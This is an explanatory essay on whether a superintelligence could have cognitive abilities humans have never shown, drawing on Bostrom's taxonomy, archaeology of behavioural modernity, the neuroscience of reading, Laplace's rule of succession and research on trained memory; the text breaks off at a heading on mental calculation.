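# Could a superintelligence find cognitive capabilities that humans have never shown?

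## What is being asked, and the argument that brains have shown most of what they can do

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) credits Good with the idea that such machines would design still better ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to popularize the word "superintelligence". His 2014 book of that name, in a passage reproduced in *AI as IA* (2025), uses it only for minds that far outdo human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". A machine that excels in only one field, such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, is at most a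 "domain-specific" superintelligence.

A superintelligence might do only what people already do, faster and with fewer mistakes. Or it might do things that no person has ever done, and perhaps some that no person could. Which to expect depends partly on how many abilities human brains have not yet shown. Some people argue that few remain, because humans have existed for so long and tried so much. Some go further and infer that no other mind will find much that is new either.

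Comparing machines with humans requires deciding what tools and knowledge the humans may use. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, point out that tools and textbooks keep raising human performance, which moves the threshold for superintelligence. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one first. The researchers therefore set a fixed standard: a superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times sooner.

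That bar suits forecasts about AI. Claims about the brain need a much stricter one, the *unaugmented brain*, which means a human brain without implants, drugs, genetic changes or outside devices. People dispute whether writing and taught techniques count as aids. Here, paper counts as an outside device, but a learned technique carried out entirely in the head does not. The *repertoire* is the set of things people have seen human brains do.

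### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book, summarises:

- A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so that the outside world would seem very slow to it.
- A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best at work that splits into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.
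- A *quality* superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster at the tasks they can.

Grace illustrates the difference with a search for a fact on the internet. A person working ten times as fast as normal would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. It is much less clear what ten times the quality would mean. Even so, in *Superintelligence*, an essay that predates the book, Bostrom (2009) calls processing speed the most obvious advantage of machines but adds that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, may matter more.

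The collective form already exists to some extent. A participant in the discussion under Grace's guide observed that Wal-Mart and South Korea each have more general problem-solving power than any living individual. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry by Leo and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, excludes such cases by requiring that the collective vastly outstrip every current cognitive system, which presumably includes companies and states. On Bostrom's account, each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so all of them could bring about the same things in the end, even though they differ in what they can do directly.

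### Degree and kind

These forms classify systems, and a second distinction classifies feats. A *difference in degree* means doing faster, more cheaply or more accurately what humans could do with enough time, training and paper. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers in a millionth of a second is an example, since a patient person could get the same answer in an afternoon or two. A *difference in kind* means doing what no human could do, however much of these they had. The usual illustration is that no chimpanzee will ever follow a proof that there are infinitely many primes, however long people teach it. A machine would differ from people in kind if it could do even one task that was similarly beyond them, such as finding a proof that rests on a concept no human could form.

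One objection, which would make the second category nearly empty, is that a quality superintelligence is only a very fast human. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that works through elementary steps on a tape, and as far as anyone knows it can compute anything that is computable. A person with enough paper can carry out the same steps. Several people raised and answered this point under Grace's guide. Some said that humans make too many slips to run a long computation, but others replied that one can design the procedure to tolerate, say, a 5 per cent error rate. A better answer was to imagine giving a monkey an unlimited computer. The monkey would know what it wanted, such as bananas, but not how to program the machine to get it. Executing a procedure is a different ability from devising one. This seems right, and it means that a person who blindly follows a machine's instructions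 has not matched its ability to devise them, which is what matters here.

Some differences in degree will still look like differences in kind. Making a computer 10 per cent faster speeds up every task a little, but finding an algorithm with a better guarantee makes some hopeless tasks easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has imagined a "codic cortex", a mental module that would model running computer code as effortlessly as the visual system models a room. A mind with such a module would hardly ever write a bug. Human programmers can already trace code by hand and prove it correct, but so slowly that they seldom bother. The codic cortex would therefore be an advance in degree by the strict definition, even though it would look like a new sense to anyone watching.

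### The exploration argument

The argument that brains have shown most of what they can do appears to have no standard statement and no known author, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. Humans have lived in great numbers, for a very long time and in very varied conditions.
2. They had strong reasons to find new mental abilities, and many of them looked.
3. For thousands of years, no unaugmented brain has shown an ability of a new kind.
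4. A search this long and varied would probably have turned up most of what there was to find.

*Conclusion:* few abilities of a new kind remain for unaugmented brains to show.

The number of people who have ever lived overstates the number of independent trials of what brains can do, because most people learned what their parents knew and spent their days on the same few kinds of work.

There is some evidence that people searched. Human Journey's *Activating transcendence* reports that every known society has used meditation, isolation, fasting, overstimulation and drugs to alter consciousness. (Drug use falls outside the strict definition of an unaugmented brain, but it widens the search.) This is a popular account, and it describes a search for religious insight. Fasting for that purpose doesn't test whether the brain could learn to hold forty numbers in mind at once. People have probably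 never tried to develop many of the abilities we can conceive of.

Whether any new cognitive capabilities have appeared is a historical question. If none have, concluding that few remain to be found still assumes that the search was good enough. A naturalist who nets a pond a thousand times and keeps catching the same twenty species can fairly conclude that few others live where the net goes, but she has learned very little about what lives in the mud at the bottom.

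A related dispute about science shows how hard it is to tell why discoveries have become rare. Phil Goetz, commenting on Grace's guide, reported from four lists of significant advances that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand between 1800 and 2000. Goetz blamed the scientific community, which he argued cannot absorb or even notice most of what its members find. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Another participant remarked that each explanation fits the facts and seems obvious to somebody. Thousands of years without a new mental ability could likewise have several explanations. There may be none left to find, the remaining ones may be hard to reach, or a few people may have reached one that nobody around them understood or passed on.

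### What people conclude from it

The most modest conclusion is that unaugmented brains have shown most of what they can do. Even this needs the further premise that the conditions people have tried resemble those that would bring out any remaining capabilities. A brain could have a capacity that appears only in response to a stimulus or kind of training unknown before modern times.

Others conclude that human performance is near the best possible, so there is little *headroom*, the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. This follows only if the limit of the brain is close to the limit of the task. No amount of human effort could establish that, because it would test only one design, the brain. Cyclists could discover everything a bicycle can do without learning how fast an aircraft flies. Ord similarly points out that an AI that improves itself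 might stall far below the limits of intelligence because of its training data, its type of algorithm or its type of chip.

Some writers look to evolution for the missing premise. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* argues that language-based intelligence stops rising at a certain level because natural selection can no longer act on further gains, and concludes that human-type intelligence is the most the universe can ever produce. Even if the biology is right, it limits only what natural selection can build, since engineers can select for whatever they can measure. Bostrom draws the opposite lesson from evolution. In a line collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*, he calls humans probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", arguing that they filled the niche because they got there first. This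 is a good reason to doubt that human brains are optimal, but it doesn't show how far from optimal they are.

AI has already surpassed the best humans at some tasks, which shows that human performance is not always the limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites several such tasks as its first argument for a "no human ceiling" assumption, that AI progress on a task will not stop at the level of the most capable human. However, these tasks are concrete and clearly defined, so they don't show how far AI could exceed humans in an area like diplomacy.

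The broadest conclusion is that no possible mind could do things of a kind that humans cannot. It depends on *universality*, the claim that human minds, given time and external memory, can understand anything that any mind can understand. *Why do people think humans are stupid* comes close to asserting this. It describes the human brain as a universal learner and suggests that the concepts no human can fully grasp are just too big for working memory, a limit that pen and paper can overcome. It also places the median human closer to the best possible bounded mind than to a honeybee. *Are human brains universal* is more careful about what universality requires. The brain would have to be able to eventually learn any real-world domain that another agent can learn, and "universal" would have to be defined in a way that doesn't also fit chimpanzees. The essay concedes that it has no rigorous definition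 of this kind. The opposing view is *cognitive closure*, which holds that a given kind of mind may be unable to form the concepts that some truth or problem requires.

One of these conclusions can be true while another is false. Brains could have reached their own limit and still be poor at most things compared with what is possible. Universality could be true while headroom is enormous, because a machine could far outperform humans without having any new kind of ability. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep and can copy themselves, even without any improvement in the quality of their thought. Learning that such a system differs from us only in degree would do little to reassure someone who worries about what it could do to us.

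### Tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball

The amount of headroom depends on the task. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses three games to sort tasks.

| Game | Best human play | Room for a better mind |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Near perfect: most children learn to force a draw | Almost none |
| Chess | Far from perfect: the best machine has beaten the best human since 1997 | Large |
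| Pinball | Poor at planning beyond a few bounces | Little, because no mind can predict the ball for long |

Predicting the path of a pinball has a *low ceiling*, meaning that even unlimited intelligence could do it only a little better than humans do. The ball's motion is chaotic, so tiny uncertainties grow until no forecast is reliable. A machine could still win at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table, both of which make prediction less necessary. Intelligence can therefore help with a task even when its outcome is hard to predict.

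Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think that much of what matters in the world is chaotic, like pinball. According to AI Impacts, they argue that detailed prediction helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, and they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts agrees that chaos reduces the benefit of each extra unit of intelligence, but says that working out good rules of thumb for a chaotic system is itself difficult, and that the Swedish figures might only mean that chief executives need charisma as well. On that reading, a superior mind's advantage shrinks but stays well above zero, which seems to me about as much as the data can support.

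Headroom also has no natural unit. Ord gives the example of a system whose reliability rises from 99 to 100 per cent, which adds only one percentage point of correct answers but makes the average time between failures infinite. Saying that humans are "near" the best possible performance at a task therefore means little without naming the scale.

### Rich domains

Writers on AI alignment call a domain *rich* relative to human intelligence if its space of possibilities is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies, and if what we know about how it works does not let us easily rule out that some event could happen or some goal could be achieved. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because people can check every line of play.

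They arrange examples on a scale that starts with tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, in that order, each treated purely as a set of rules. Next is tic-tac-toe in the real world, where a player can bribe the opponent or switch the pieces, followed by the human brain, the internet and finally the real world as a whole.

If the brain is a rich domain, as these writers classify it, the exploration argument has a problem. Its fourth premise treats human history as a fairly thorough search, and humans by definition cannot search a rich domain thoroughly. But the writers only list the brain as rich, without arguing for it. They also want safety plans that do not depend on a machine's having few options, so they lean towards calling a domain rich when in doubt. Richness would weaken the inference from "nothing new has appeared" to "little remains", but a vast space can still hold nothing worth finding.

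Only particular cases can take the matter further, and each raises the same three questions. Did a brain or a machine do something that humans had not done before? If so, could a person have done it with enough time, training and paper, or was it new in kind? Did it come from practice, an outside device, a stimulus not found in nature, or a mind built differently from ours?

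## The historical record: what human minds have newly done since the Stone Age

The third premise of the exploration argument is that no unaugmented brain has shown a new kind of ability for thousands of years. To test this, we need to know when the last new kinds of ability appeared. Archaeologists have to infer this from beads, blades and painted walls, and they have disagreed for decades about what these imply.

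### A revolution or a slow build-up

Archaeologists use "behavioural modernity" for the habits that set recent hunter-gatherers apart from much earlier humans, such as art, ornaments, bone tools, fishing and long-distance trade. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006), a lecture handout, gives the two main accounts of its origin. In 2000 Richard Klein argued that fully modern behaviour appeared only 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, and proposed that a favourable genetic mutation caused it. Before then, he wrote, people made much the same informal tools everywhere for very long periods, left no unequivocal art and built nothing that archaeologists can still see.

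Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in the same year that no such revolution took place. Most of the supposedly new habits appear in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in space and time, which suggests that people developed them gradually and later carried them to other continents. They blamed the older view on a Eurocentric reading of the record.

The two sides also differ over what counts as evidence. Klein accepts a claim of early art only if it involves fairly large numbers of highly patterned objects from sealed, deeply layered deposits. That standard guards against mistaking accidental scratches for art. But early art was probably rare and most of it has perished, so the standard is likely to give a late date for the first art even if people began making it earlier.

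Later finds have mostly favoured the slow build-up. Shell beads became more common in Morocco and Algeria between 100,000 and 95,000 years ago, and people at Katanda in central Africa were making elaborate bone tools about 88,000 years ago, according to *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution*. Nature Asia's *Earliest known rock art from Indonesia* (2026) reports a hand stencil at least 67,800 years old in a cave on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* describes a scene painted on the same island at least 51,200 years ago, in which human-like figures interact with a pig, as the earliest surviving picture that tells a story. Art this old should not exist in Indonesia if modern behaviour began in Africa 50,000 years ago.

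Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, collected 15 estimates of when the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa separated from everyone else, the oldest known division among living humans. The middle value for whole genomes is about 135,000 years ago. Every population on both sides of the division has full language, so they reason that the capacity for language must be at least that old. They also say that symbolic behaviour, such as engraving patterns on ochre at Blombos Cave in South Africa about 77,000 years ago, became routine only after about 100,000 years ago, and suggest that language triggered it. The minimum age for language is uncertain because the ranges in the 15 studies run from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago, and a useful mutation could have spread by interbreeding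 after the division.

Some evidence still supports the late date. Fossils and tools place *Homo sapiens* in Eurasia more than 70,000 years ago, yet most of the ancestry of living non-Africans comes from people who spread out considerably later. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* notes that the later people's advantage needs explaining. A better brain could explain it, but the evidence for one is thin. Klein and others pointed to a variant of FOXP2, the so-called language gene, but researchers later found that variant in Neanderthal DNA, according to American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*. Fossil skulls show the size of a brain but very little about its wiring. Klein himself says that his hypothesis has few followers, according to Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter*.

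Planer and Pain (2024), in *Expanding the causal menu*, report that almost everyone in the field now rejects a sudden origin. Their best argument against a genetic cause is that innovations appear in a region, last for a while, vanish, and return much later, presumably because somebody invented them again. A gene for better thinking is unlikely to come and go like that. Changes in population density could explain the pattern, because large, well-connected groups keep skills alive that small ones lose, although more than two thirds of the tests collected in one survey fail to support this explanation. Changes in the risk of running out of food could also explain it, because people benefit more from making elaborate tools when that risk is high. Planer and Pain leave open whether some change in the brain also contributed. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* raises the possibility that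 genetic change followed from new habits.

Neither account directly contradicts the third premise, because 40,000 years ago is long before the "thousands of years" in that premise begin. But they have different implications for the fourth premise, that a search this long would have turned up most of what there was to find. If Klein is right, people began to show new abilities soon after they got the brains for them, and a long period without new ones afterwards suggests that little remains to be found. If the build-up was slow, people with full-sized brains and probably with language lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone painted a scene. An observer 100,000 years ago could have seemed justified in making the exploration argument, but would have been badly wrong.

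The record also contains much longer pauses than the one at issue. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* describes how, until about 100,000 years ago, each new stone technology was followed by hundreds of thousands of years, and sometimes more than a million, in which almost nothing changed. The comparison is imperfect because several of those pauses ended when a different species with a bigger brain arrived. Practical Ethics' *A Second Human Singularity?* reports that some researchers date the last biological change in the human brain to between 60,000 and 70,000 years ago. If they are right, people have learned everything they have learned to do since then with the same kind of brain.

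### What reading does to a brain

Reading is the best candidate for an ability that appeared after the Stone Age. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and literacy became widespread only in the last few hundred years (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026, *The reading brain*). That is too little time for natural selection to have produced a brain circuit for reading, so readers must use parts of the brain that evolved for something else.

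In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) studied which parts of the brain change when people learn to read. They scanned 63 adults from Portugal and Brazil: 10 who could not read, 22 who had never attended school but had learned to read as adults, and 31 who had gone to school as children. Eleven of the schooled readers had the same social and economic background as the illiterates, which helped to separate the effects of literacy from those of wealth. The scanner tracked blood flow, a sign of brain activity, while participants looked at faces, houses, tools, checkerboards and strings of letters, and heard or saw short sentences.

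Much of the difference lay in a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere called the visual word form area. The better people read, the more strongly this patch responded to letters, and reading skill accounted for 46.5 per cent of the variation between individuals. In good readers, written sentences also activated nearly all of the left-hemisphere network that handles speech. In illiterate people, a written instruction to do a sum produced no activity in the brain's calculating regions, whereas a spoken one activated them as well as it did in anyone else.

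Literacy also affected how the brain responds to speech and to simple visual patterns. The planum temporale, a region that processes speech sounds, responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in literate people as in illiterate people. Even the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes what the eyes see, responded more strongly in literate people to horizontal checkerboard strips, which are oriented like a line of text, but not to vertical ones.

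Nearly all of this held for the people who had learned to read as adults. They read less well and used a wider network, on both sides of the brain, but their word area still responded to letters. That response rose quickly between non-readers and late learners and then levelled off, so a modest amount of reading skill seems enough to establish it.

This kind of comparison can mislead because readers differ from non-readers in many other ways, and only ten of the participants could not read. For example, Dehaene and colleagues found that some brain regions seemed to respond more strongly to faces and houses in good readers, but this difference was more closely associated with living in a city than with being able to read.

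An experiment avoids this difficulty. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, randomly assigned five-year-olds who could not yet read to one of two summer courses. One taught letters and their sounds, the other spoken vocabulary and grammar, and both lasted 30 hours over two weeks. Afterwards the two groups' responses to words in the future word area had diverged, so the lessons had caused a change. Oddly, most of the difference came from a weaker response to words in the children who had studied spoken language, and the letter group did not yet show a reader's stronger response to words than to faces or cars.

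Researchers also dispute whether learning to read weakens other brain functions. If each new skill pushes out an old one, a brain's repertoire can change but can't grow much. Dehaene's theory, *neuronal recycling*, predicts some competition, and his group found that the word area responded less to faces in people who could read, especially those who had learned as children. The strongest responses to faces elsewhere did not decline. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, studied adults who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate and found no such loss. Among the children in Yeatman's letter course, those whose response to words grew most tended to show growing responses to faces as well. The evidence suggests that any loss is small, and nobody has shown that learning to read makes people worse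 at recognising faces.

### Is reading an ability or an aid?

The act of reading does not break the third premise, because it needs a page and paper counts as an outside device, but learning to read also changes what people can do without a page. Literate people can split a spoken word into its smallest sounds and rearrange them, for instance by removing the first sound, and Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier research showing that this skill comes with literacy. In their own study, when participants had to judge whether something they heard was a real word, a site in or next to the word area became active in every literate group but not in the illiterate participants. The readers seem to have called up the spelling of a word that they had only heard. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar point in a lecture that Jankovic (2024) describes in *A possible future for expanding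 cognition*, that literacy, unlike a smartphone, "cannot easily be taken away".

By the strict definition, at least part of literacy is an ability of the unaugmented brain, and it is at most a few thousand years old. Using learned techniques to remember long lists is arguably another such ability.

A better objection is that reading joins two old abilities, vision and language, in an unusual way and adds nothing of a new kind. According to Ghuman and colleagues, people already had pathways linking lip shapes to sounds and the sight of an object to its name. The word area sits where these pathways meet, and practice tunes the pathways to letters.

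But a similar description would fit any skill a brain could acquire, because a brain can only work with its existing circuits. If combinations of old parts never count as new, then nothing a human learns could refute the premise, and the premise is no longer a claim about history. It seems more sensible to ask whether people can do something that their ancestors could not have done and would not have predicted. Reading passes that test easily. A person 20,000 years ago had no reason to suspect that a few months' practice with small marks would let her take in a stranger's words in silence.

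Even so, one clear exception in 5,000 years would not weaken the exploration argument much, because it concludes only that *few* new abilities remain. The long delay before humans began to read weakens it more. Scientific American's *For the Illiterate Adult, Learning to Read Produces Enormous Brain Changes* describes illiterate women in northern India who reached a first-grade level after six months of lessons. Their brains had not been what kept them from reading. If the capacity for language is 135,000 years old and the capacity to read came with it or not long after, then humans were able to learn to read for well over a hundred thousand years without noticing, because they had no writing to look at and no reason to study it.

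### Who does the searching

No single person invented reading as it now exists. The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, offers an account of how groups of people find such skills. He pictures the brain as a very large box of mental tools that can connect in many ways. Evolution searches through the possible connections over many generations, and each person searches again while learning. When humans became able to copy one another's behaviour reliably, a third search began, through culture, and it runs much faster than genetic evolution. This search covers all kinds of practices, including which parts of the brain to use together and when. Hanson thinks this explains how human abilities could grow rapidly while the brain's parts stayed similar to those of other primates.

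Reading fits this account well, although Hanson doesn't use it as an example. The practice spread and led people to use vision and language together in a way no one had before.

The account supports the exploration argument's second premise, because it implies that people searched even when nobody intended to. Any habit that somebody tried and others copied was part of the search. But the account also weakens the argument, because people mostly vary what their culture already does, and so search mostly near existing practices. A combination of mental tools that becomes useful only after several useless steps could stay hidden for a very long time. Go players have searched in this way for millennia, and theirs is one of the few such searches that machines have since been able to check.

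Even the most effective cultural search can only rearrange the tools that human brains contain. Hanson expects artificial systems, by contrast, to improve as their builders collect more and better tools.

Chiang puts more weight on inventions than on the brain. In Pirelli's *The Next Cognitive Revolution*, he calls writing a cognitive technology, a tool for thinking as well as for keeping records. Almost every child learns to speak without lessons, but people painted caves and made necklaces for tens of thousands of years before anyone thought to put speech into marks. Thousands of languages still have no written form. Writing also took centuries to improve, as people added spaces between words, lowercase letters and punctuation. Chiang expects computers to provide a successor to writing that will make it easy to express ideas we now struggle to put into lines of words, though he can't say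 what it will look like. People tend not to appreciate a new way of thinking until they are fluent in it. Chiang observes that Socrates still distrusted writing, although his culture had used the alphabet for centuries.

In *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Olsen describes Chiang's essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (2021) as a case against the fear of an "intelligence explosion", I. J. Good's idea that machines could design still better machines. If thinking improves mainly through tools that a whole society builds and shares, then it is civilisations that get smarter, and a single clever mind may be unable to do much to improve itself.

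That is a reason to doubt that one machine working alone would advance rapidly, but a poor reason to think that human minds have shown most of what they can do. Chiang's view of writing implies that they have not, because if a better tool than writing is still to come, so are the abilities people will gain by using it. His view is also compatible with machines inventing cognitive tools, since a large group of them that shared what it learned would be a civilisation in the relevant sense.

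### How thorough was the search?

Two rough calculations help show how much the long human search can prove. The first estimates how likely the next generation is to produce a new kind of ability if we accept the third premise and suppose that none has appeared in 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases, the *rule of succession*. Suppose that each generation has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and that before looking at the record we treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a long run of failures makes the high values of *p* hard to believe. Averaging *p* over what remains gives

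P(success on the next trial) = 1 / (*n* + 2).

With *n* = 200 this is 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* generations is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). For another 200 generations that is 200/401, or almost exactly one half. So the rule makes a new ability unlikely within a lifetime but gives roughly even odds of one over the next 5,000 years. Odds that high do not show that hardly any new abilities are left, so the rule is not strong support for the exploration argument.

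The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. By common estimates, about 117 billion people have ever been born. If each person is one trial and births continue at about 130 million a year, the next generation will add some 3.3 billion trials, and that generation's chance of success rises from 0.5 to about 2.7 per cent.

More basically, the rule covers only searches like the past ones. It requires *p* to stay the same, and *p* changes whenever people start to live, learn or experiment in a new way, as the history of writing shows. If humans have had language for 135,000 years, about 5,200 generations passed before anyone wrote. Laplace's rule would have given the next generation about a 0.02 per cent chance of inventing writing. People then invented it separately in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica within roughly 3,000 years. After such a long wait, three lucky accidents so close together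 are hard to believe. More likely, life in large settled societies had raised the odds. The 200 generations also don't count as trials for a mind that isn't a human brain.

The second calculation supports the other side. If 117 billion people lived for 30 years each on average, humanity has had about 10²⁰ seconds of experience. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, sequences of 20 words. If every human who ever lived had heard a different sequence in every second of life, they would have heard one in 10⁶⁰ of them. Most of these sequences are gibberish, but even if only one in 10³⁰ made sense, people would have heard one in 10³⁰ of those. The calculation also leaves out images, music and everything else that can reach a brain.

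A brain has far fewer different abilities than possible inputs or connections, so the huge number of untried inputs and connections doesn't mean that almost everything a brain can do is still unexplored. Most inputs produce familiar behaviour. Someone who understands a sentence about a brown dog in a barn needs no new ability to understand the same sentence about a grey horse. Similarly, we can be satisfied that a calculator can add without trying every pair of ten-digit numbers. Hanson's picture of the brain also suggests this, because he thinks that many different combinations of mental tools do the same job. He guesses that one could delete 50 to 90 per cent of the tools in a computer copy of a human brain before it got worse at many kinds of work.

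If people's experience consisted of 10²⁰ random one-second samples, it would almost certainly reveal any behaviour triggered by more than one input in 10¹⁹. Human experience isn't random, though, since people mostly hear what others around them say, and some of the abilities that matter take longer than a second to appear. Thirty hours of careful teaching did not give Yeatman's five-year-olds a brain response specific to words, and the women in India needed six months to read like a first-grader. All of human life amounts to only about seven trillion half-year trials, and people spent nearly all of those on things that somebody had already taught them.

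## Trained memory and mental calculation

Steve Faloon, a student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, spent hundreds of hours over two years from 1978 practising a mental skill that nobody could teach him. Very few people have done this, and his results show how much someone with an ordinary brain can improve through practice alone.

### From seven digits to eighty

Faloon listened to random digits, one per second, and then repeated them in order. After a correct answer the next list was one digit longer, and after a mistake it was one digit shorter. At first he could repeat about seven digits, as most people can. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79 (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, 1980).

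Anders Ericsson, who ran the experiment with William Chase, explains in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that earlier researchers had seen students improve at this task but hadn't recorded how they did it. So the two psychologists asked Faloon after every list what he had been thinking. *Skill and Working Memory* (1982) reports that Faloon began by repeating the digits to himself. By the fourth day he could recall eight or nine and told them he had reached his limit, but the next day he got past ten.

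Faloon was a keen long-distance runner, and he had started to hear the digits as running times. The digits 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. For groups that made no sensible time he later added years and ages, so that 896 became a very old man of 89.6. His full method worked like this:

1. Before a list began, he decided how to divide it, for instance into several groups of four digits followed by several groups of three.
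2. As each group arrived, he turned the one before it into a time, an age or a year.
3. He linked each of these to its place in the plan, such as the second group of four.
4. To answer, he went through the places in order, recalled the time or age at each one and turned it back into digits. Only the last few digits had to be kept in mind by repetition.

Chase and Ericsson call this plan of places a *retrieval structure*. When it held too many groups for Faloon to keep in order, he arranged them into clusters, and later arranged the clusters into larger ones. The retrieval structure seems to have mattered a lot, because another volunteer, who turned digits into dates and times of day but never developed such a structure, got stuck at about 18 digits.

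Several experiments supported Faloon's account of his method. Early on, lists that he could not interpret as running times cut his span by about 20 per cent, and lists containing only running times raised it by more than 25 per cent. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before answering, he forgot only the last group of digits, so the others must already have been in long-term memory. His short-term memory did not seem to have grown. Chase and Ericsson put its reliable capacity at three or four items, with or without practice, and his span for letters stayed the same.

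A second runner, Dario Donatelli, learned the system and reached 68 digits, so Faloon's success did not depend on a unique brain. The longest spans previously reported in the scientific literature were around 20 digits, mostly from expert mental calculators, and the two college runners more than tripled that within a few years. Faloon had underestimated his own limit by a factor of about nine, even though he was as well placed as anyone to judge it.

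### An ancient technique and modern records

Faloon had partly reinvented an old technique. In the *method of loci*, or memory palace, a person imagines walking along a familiar route and leaving a picture of each item at successive points. She recalls the items by imagining the same walk again. According to *Delaying memory decline*, the ancient Greeks and Romans used such techniques to deliver long speeches from memory.

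Competitors in modern memory contests combine this method with codes for digits and playing cards. In one popular code, each two-digit number stands for a person, an action and an object, so six digits make a single scene. *An introduction to memory competitions, records and techniques* (Wiederhold, 2025) gives the example of 023682, which becomes a snowman slam-dunking a flag.

The first world championship took place in 1991. *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* lists results from the early contests onwards, and most of them now look modest. Two organisations have held separate world championships since 2017, and the table gives the better of their results.

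| Task | Early record | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Digits heard at one per second | 128 (2001) | 660 (2024) |
| Digits read in five minutes | 132 (1993) | 642 (2024) |
| Digits read in an hour | 900 (1993) | 4,620 (2019) |
| Random words read in 15 minutes | 125 (1993) | 335 (2019) |
| Time to memorise a shuffled pack of cards | 149 seconds (1991) | 12.74 seconds (2018) |
| Digits of pi recited | 930 (1973) | 70,030 (2015) |

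Wiederhold attributes the rise to better codes, more competitors, practice software and the knowledge of what others have achieved. Memorising 50 digits in five minutes was impressive in the early years, but now even children and people over 60 attempt a few hundred. Talent seems to matter less than one might expect, since the world champions all credit their training. Enrico Marraffa, who won a world title in 2024, reported practising about three hours a day for five months.

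Some records may be close to a limit. The International Association of Memory lists Alex Mullen's 2025 time of 12.25 seconds for memorising a pack of cards on a screen, which is only half a second faster than the 2018 record for the same number of cards. Mullen told Wiederhold that in a practice run of 11.89 seconds, he spent about nine seconds recognising the cards and turning them into pictures. If so, memorising the pictures instantly would save him only about three seconds.

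Longer tasks show a different limit. Wiederhold measures performance in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question and a decimal digit is worth about 3.3 bits. The records roughly follow the formula

*R* ≈ 47.8 × *T*⁻⁰·³⁶,

where *R* is the number of bits memorised per second and *T* is the study time in seconds. The total amount memorised is *R* × *T*, which grows as *T*⁰·⁶⁴. Doubling the study time therefore adds only about 56 per cent to the total, probably because competitors must spend more of it revising what they would otherwise forget.

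All these totals are tiny compared with what a machine can store. The 4,620 digits that a champion learned in an hour come to about two kilobytes, which a cheap phone can store without error in far less than a second. The brain's limit at this task, whatever it is, is far below the best possible performance.

### What six weeks of training changes

To find out whether champions have unusual brains to begin with, the neuroscientists Martin Dresler, Boris Konrad and colleagues compared 23 leading memory athletes with ordinary people. According to the British Neuroscience Association's *How to super-size your memory* (2017), scans showed nothing special about the athletes' brain anatomy. Their brains differed in connectivity, the extent to which activity in different regions rises and falls together.

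The team then trained beginners. According to Stanford Medicine's *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections* (2017), they divided 51 people into three groups. One group practised the method of loci for half an hour a day for six weeks, another practised keeping track of several items in mind at once, and the third had no training. Before and after this period, everyone tried to learn a list of 72 words. The method of loci group improved from an average of 27 words to about 60. The other two groups improved much less, so neither general mental exercise nor familiarity with the test can explain most of the gain.

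Training also made the beginners' patterns of connectivity more like those of the athletes. The closer the resemblance, the more a person's memory had improved, even four months later. The study's abstract, which Stanford Health Care reproduces, describes the changes as distributed across brain networks rather than concentrated in one region. *The method of loci in the context of psychological research* cites other studies that link use of the method to structural differences in grey and white matter. Training alters the brain, as learning to read does, but a trained brain still counts as unaugmented.

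### Calculating on an imaginary abacus

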